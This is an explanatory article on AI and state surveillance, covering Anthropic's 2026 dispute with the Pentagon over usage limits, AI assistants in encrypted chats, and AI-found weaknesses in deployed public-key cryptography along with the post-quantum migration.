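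A language model that searches everyone's messages would identify a government's opponents more reliably than it would identify terrorists. Terrorism is the usual justification for collecting everyone's messages, but terrorists are so rare that most of the people even an accurate model flags are innocent. Opposition is common, so the same model would be right about nearly everyone it flagged as an opponent. False alarms also matter less to a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people. In Xinjiang, using too much electricity was enough to prompt a visit from an officer.

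A model that flags more people leads to more of these visits, but software can impose lighter penalties by itself, such as closing an account or refusing to sell a train ticket.

### "Any lawful use"

In February 2026 Anthropic and the American government disagreed publicly over whether the government may use models this way. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for work that included intelligence analysis. Its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered in January that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

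Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but argued that the law on domestic surveillance had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anybody's life "automatically and at massive scale".

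Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The department and Anthropic may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". An agency might break no law by buying data on millions of people and having a model write a profile of each. Anthropic's restriction would have mattered most in cases like this, where the law didn't prohibit the surveillance.

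The department also had a practical concern, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and can change what it will refuse to do. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions on Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done. Writing for a think tank sympathetic to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical software should not control lawful military uses of it. That is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but President Trump went further and ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", which also restricted military contractors' use of it.

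Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Writing for EFF in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) welcomed the decision but noted that it did not settle whether a company's limits on how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech.

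On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation, and that a supplier can pose a risk under the law even if its intentions are good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage and deception, not for a supplier that openly enforces its own terms, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

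That designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request.

The outcome will affect how much pressure the government can put on suppliers, but it will probably have little effect on the cost of reading messages. An agency that can't use Claude can download an open-weight model, which no supplier can switch off. A contractual limit also binds only the customer who signs it, whereas end-to-end encryption keeps the text from everyone without the key.

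### Assistants inside encrypted chats

An AI assistant can get round end-to-end encryption because it works on messages after the phone has decrypted them. If someone asks an assistant whose model runs on a company's servers to summarise a group chat, the phone has to send the messages there. Unless the company has built special protections, it can read them, store them and hand them over under a court order. The assistant is much like the hidden participant that Levy and Robinson proposed, except that one member of the group has invited it and the others may not know.

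In April 2025 WhatsApp introduced a setting that stops people in a chat from using its messages in WhatsApp's AI features, but it can't stop them from copying the text into another app. Operating systems can also capture messages. Microsoft's Recall feature takes frequent screenshots of a Windows computer so its owner can search them later, and in 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default.

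One solution is to run the model on the phone, so that the messages never leave it. Phones can run only fairly small models, but these are often good enough to summarise a chat. Spyware such as Pegasus could still copy the summaries, taking a short digest instead of thousands of messages. Software that can summarise a conversation could also report it, so if a government wanted phones to scan for grooming, much of the necessary software would already be installed.

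Apple announced another approach in 2024, and WhatsApp a similar one in 2025. Both use a larger model on a server designed to keep its operator from seeing the messages:

1. The phone asks the server for a signed description of the software it is running, and checks this against a public list of approved versions.
2. If they match, the phone encrypts the request with a key that only that protected server can use.
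3. An independent company relays the request and hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard to send one person's messages to a compromised machine.
4. The server decrypts the messages in protected memory, returns the answer and deletes both.

This would make bulk reading much harder than it is on an ordinary server, but users have to trust the hardware as well as the mathematics. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secrets from widely used chips of this kind with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which an outside hacker rarely has but a data centre's operator always does. Outside experts can inspect the published software, but most users will rely on their phones to check it, using software from the same company that runs the service.

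## AI models find weaknesses in deployed cryptography, 2026

Signal, WhatsApp and encrypted websites depend on mathematics that makes their traffic impractical to read without a key. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased AI models, found that some of that mathematics is weaker than cryptographers had thought. The companies have not said which part is affected or how much weaker it is.

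### Problems that nobody has proved hard

Public-key encryption needs a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo. RSA, a method from 1977, multiplies two large prime numbers. A computer does this instantly, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Diffie and Hellman's method relies on the discrete logarithm problem. Signal's protocol and most websites use a version of their method that replaces remainders with points on an elliptic curve.

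Cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on an encryption method would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. The belief that this problem takes a lot of computation to solve is called a hardness assumption. How hard the problem is remains an open question, as Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The main evidence for the assumption is that many capable people have tried to solve the problem and failed.

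Evidence that an encryption method is secure can be overturned quickly. SIKE, a newer method, had passed early rounds of NIST's tests when researchers broke it in 2022 with an hour's computing on an ordinary PC, as Govind Pimpale recounts in AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026).

Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built one, but in August 2024 NIST published replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but, as far as anyone knows, takes an enormous amount of computation in hundreds.

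### Two separate sets of findings

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers on lattices with results that its AI had helped discover. They describe an attack on the kind of structured lattices used in the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions", and that the papers did not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

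Two days later, NSA (2026) urged everyone who runs or supplies American national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but named no algorithm. In a joint statement the same day, NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice.

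Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the NSA's push followed Anthropic's lattice results. Despite the timing, those results would have been a strange reason to hurry, because they concerned the standards that the NSA was telling people to adopt.

By then the big AI companies had reportedly stopped much of this research at the NSA's request. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. The Information reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November.

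On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued their own joint statement, which did not mention a pause. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and restricted access to the findings.

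### What outsiders have worked out

Neither the companies nor the government has disclosed which algorithms are affected, how the attacks work, what it would cost to break a key or exactly when the researchers found the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about them.

In its technical advice, the NSA tells organisations to check for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. This flags P-256 and Curve25519, the 256-bit curves that secure most web connections and chats, but the NSA still accepts RSA in places. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concluded from this advice in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no advance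 in quantum hardware.

Hurst was less sure, because NSA guidance from 2025 had already specified P-384 and large RSA keys. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) first reached much the same conclusion as Valsorda, then added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had been briefed by the government or the AI firms, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. A weakness in the 256-bit curves is the best guess, but it rests on one anonymous source and a reading of official wording that also has an innocent explanation.

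### How broken is broken?

Schneier reminded his readers that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can use the weakness to read anything. A broken algorithm therefore does not necessarily make surveillance cheaper.

The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose a dollar buys 100 trillion steps (an invented figure) and an agency spends $10.5 billion, the American signals intelligence budget for 2012, entirely on breaking keys.

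| Steps the attack needs | Cost per key | Keys broken for $10.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | $3.4 trillion trillion | None |
| 2⁸⁰ | $12 billion | None |
| 2⁷⁰ | $12 million | about 890 |
| 2⁶⁰ | $11,500 | about 910,000 |
| 2⁵⁰ | $11 | about 930 million |

An attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a serious break, although attacking each key would still cost about $13 quadrillion. Valsorda thinks the agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread" could describe a barely practical attack that few organisations can afford. Such an attack would be near the middle of the table.

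At $11,500, a key would cost about as much as Poland paid per person for Pegasus. But an agency can attack a recording without touching anybody's phone, so it runs much less risk of discovery than a spyware customer. At $11 a key, an agency could search the connections of people it did not suspect of anything. A better algorithm could move an agency from one row to the next for every key of that type at once, without new hardware or staff.

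The number of keys an attacker must break to read one person's messages depends on the protocol. A simple web connection may use a single key exchange, whereas Signal's protocol mixes in a new secret whenever a conversation changes direction. If someone's chats changed direction 10,000 times a year, an attacker would have to solve about 5,000 problems to follow them all. At $11 each, this would cost some $56,000, so the protocol would still prevent mass reading. This protection would be weaker if the attack could reuse work across keys, as the one on Logjam's primes did, but the public does not know whether it can.

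### Messages already in storage

An agency can record encrypted traffic, including the public keys that the two sides exchange at the start, and decrypt it later if someone finds a better attack. People call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Switching to stronger encryption does not protect messages that the agency has already recorded.

The main requirement is access to the traffic. The NSA, GCHQ and the Salt Typhoon hackers have all had access to some, and any government that controls its country's networks has it too. NSA rules that the Guardian published in 2013 let the agency keep encrypted communications for as long as it needed to try to break them. Since 2018, Russia has required telecommunications companies to store the content of calls and texts for up to six months.

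Encrypted messages are cheap to store. If each of the 36,500 messages that a person sends and receives in a year takes a kilobyte when encrypted, a year's messages for 330 million people would fill about 12,000 terabytes. At an assumed $30 a terabyte, the disks would cost about $360,000. Storing all their internet traffic, at an assumed 50 gigabytes a month each, would cost nearly $6 billion a year, mostly for video. An agency would therefore use metadata to pick out the connections to messaging services.

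The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. It did not describe its own collection, and the amount that any agency has stored is secret. A local police force has probably stored none, so breaking the encryption would not give it access to old messages unless a larger agency shared its recordings. The break would mostly benefit the few governments that had been tapping networks for years. After decryption, they could use a language model to read a year of one person's messages for less than a dollar.

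### Who should be allowed to look?

Constantin (2026), citing Reuters in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, reports that the NSA is considering rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive AI research on code-breaking and give the agency a first look at the findings. Faisal adds that the proposals would limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses with AI. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime".

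The case for restriction is strong in the short term. Anyone who learned the method could use it before most organisations had replaced their encryption, and even a few months' delay would protect many of them. The AI companies accept part of this argument. They are keeping their methods secret and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks.

But Anthropic and OpenAI also defended the research. They test what a model can do to cryptography before releasing it. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. OpenAI told its researchers to stop working on cryptography, but Schneier expects this to help for only a few months, until open-source models catch up.

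Goldwasser supports coordinating with security agencies and allowing time to fix deployed systems before details of a discovery are published, but she opposes slowing down discovery itself. She argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

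Her distinction seems right, though it doesn't settle who should decide when to publish. The NSA is a poor choice to decide alone because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and if it learned of a weakness first, it could exploit it before anyone else knew. Soghoian notes that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. The NSA did warn the public in this case, but if Anthropic paused its work in October because of these findings, the warning came about two months later.

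### If strangers could no longer share a secret

In September, before these announcements, Pimpale argued that AI might eventually defeat public-key encryption altogether. He drew on a 1995 article in which the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in. Two strangers in "Cryptomania" can agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens, whereas in "Minicrypt" they can't, but symmetric encryption still works.

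Pimpale thinks symmetric encryption is safer than public-key encryption because there are countless ways to scramble data thoroughly, and it would be surprising if one method broke them all. Public-key encryption needs problems with a lot of mathematical structure, which an attacker may also be able to use, and researchers have found only a few that seem suitable.

He expects AI to be good at finding such attacks because it is easy to check whether an attack recovers the key. Developers can train models on weakened versions of an algorithm and then make the problems harder. Models could also follow up far more leads than the few thousand cryptography researchers can. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found new attacks on a simplified version of AES, the standard symmetric cipher, and on a post-quantum method that NIST was evaluating.

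In Minicrypt, people could still encrypt their disks, and software makers could still sign updates. Two friends could meet and set up a shared key by scanning a code from each other's phones. Signal's protocol could still use its chain of one-way functions to derive new message keys from that shared key. But it could no longer lock out someone who had copied the current keys, because that depends on exchanging new public keys.

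Strangers would need an intermediary to give them both a key, much as a SIM card holds a secret that the phone company also has. The intermediary could then read everything, and a government could order it to do so, which Pimpale compares to bringing back the Clipper chip. He suggests splitting each key among, say, five providers in different countries, so that reconstructing it would require any three of them to cooperate. This would protect people from a single government but not from several acting together.

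Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had offered a more hopeful view in July, quoted in Willison (2026). He thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its public-key algorithms. He expected attacks to eliminate the weak candidates and increase confidence in the rest. Green made an exception for the possibility that we live in Minicrypt, so he and Pimpale disagree mainly about how likely that is.

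The December findings don't settle the question. They show that AI can find weaknesses in mathematics that experts had studied for decades, as Pimpale predicted. But if the companies are right that the post-quantum standards don't share those weaknesses, the findings weaken one family of problems but not another, which is some way short of every method failing.

Pimpale also argues that frequent breaks could make public-key encryption useless in practice, because replacing an algorithm has historically taken 10 to 20 years. This is a good argument about power stations and satellites but a weaker one about phones, whose software a few companies can update in months.

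### The replacement so far

Google's Chrome browser began using post-quantum key exchange by default in April 2024, and Firefox followed later that year. Apple added it to the iPhone's web connections in September 2025. It works only if the website supports it too. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of sites, reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled had this protection.

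Signal added post-quantum protection to the start of conversations in September 2023 and began extending it to later key changes in October 2025. Apple did both for iMessage in March 2024. WhatsApp runs its own version of Signal's protocol, so Signal's upgrades do not automatically protect WhatsApp's users.

Most of these systems are hybrids that combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. This partly addresses a concern raised by Schneier, who was surprised by the NSA's advice because post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied. If the elliptic curve failed, a hybrid would be as secure as ML-KEM alone.

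Governments are moving more slowly. An executive order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 31 December 2030 to replace key exchange in their most important systems, and until 31 December 2031 to replace digital signatures, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). The previous deadline was 2035. New equipment for national security systems must use post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027. Google aims to finish its migration by 2029, while Anthropic and OpenAI have brought theirs forward to the first half of 2027.

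Signatures are harder to replace because a system remains open to forgery until its owner removes every old key it trusts. Some devices check software updates with a key built into the hardware, and NSA warns that owners may have to replace the whole device. A rushed upgrade can also take important systems offline, and Soghoian fears that organisations will panic because nobody has told them which algorithms to replace first.
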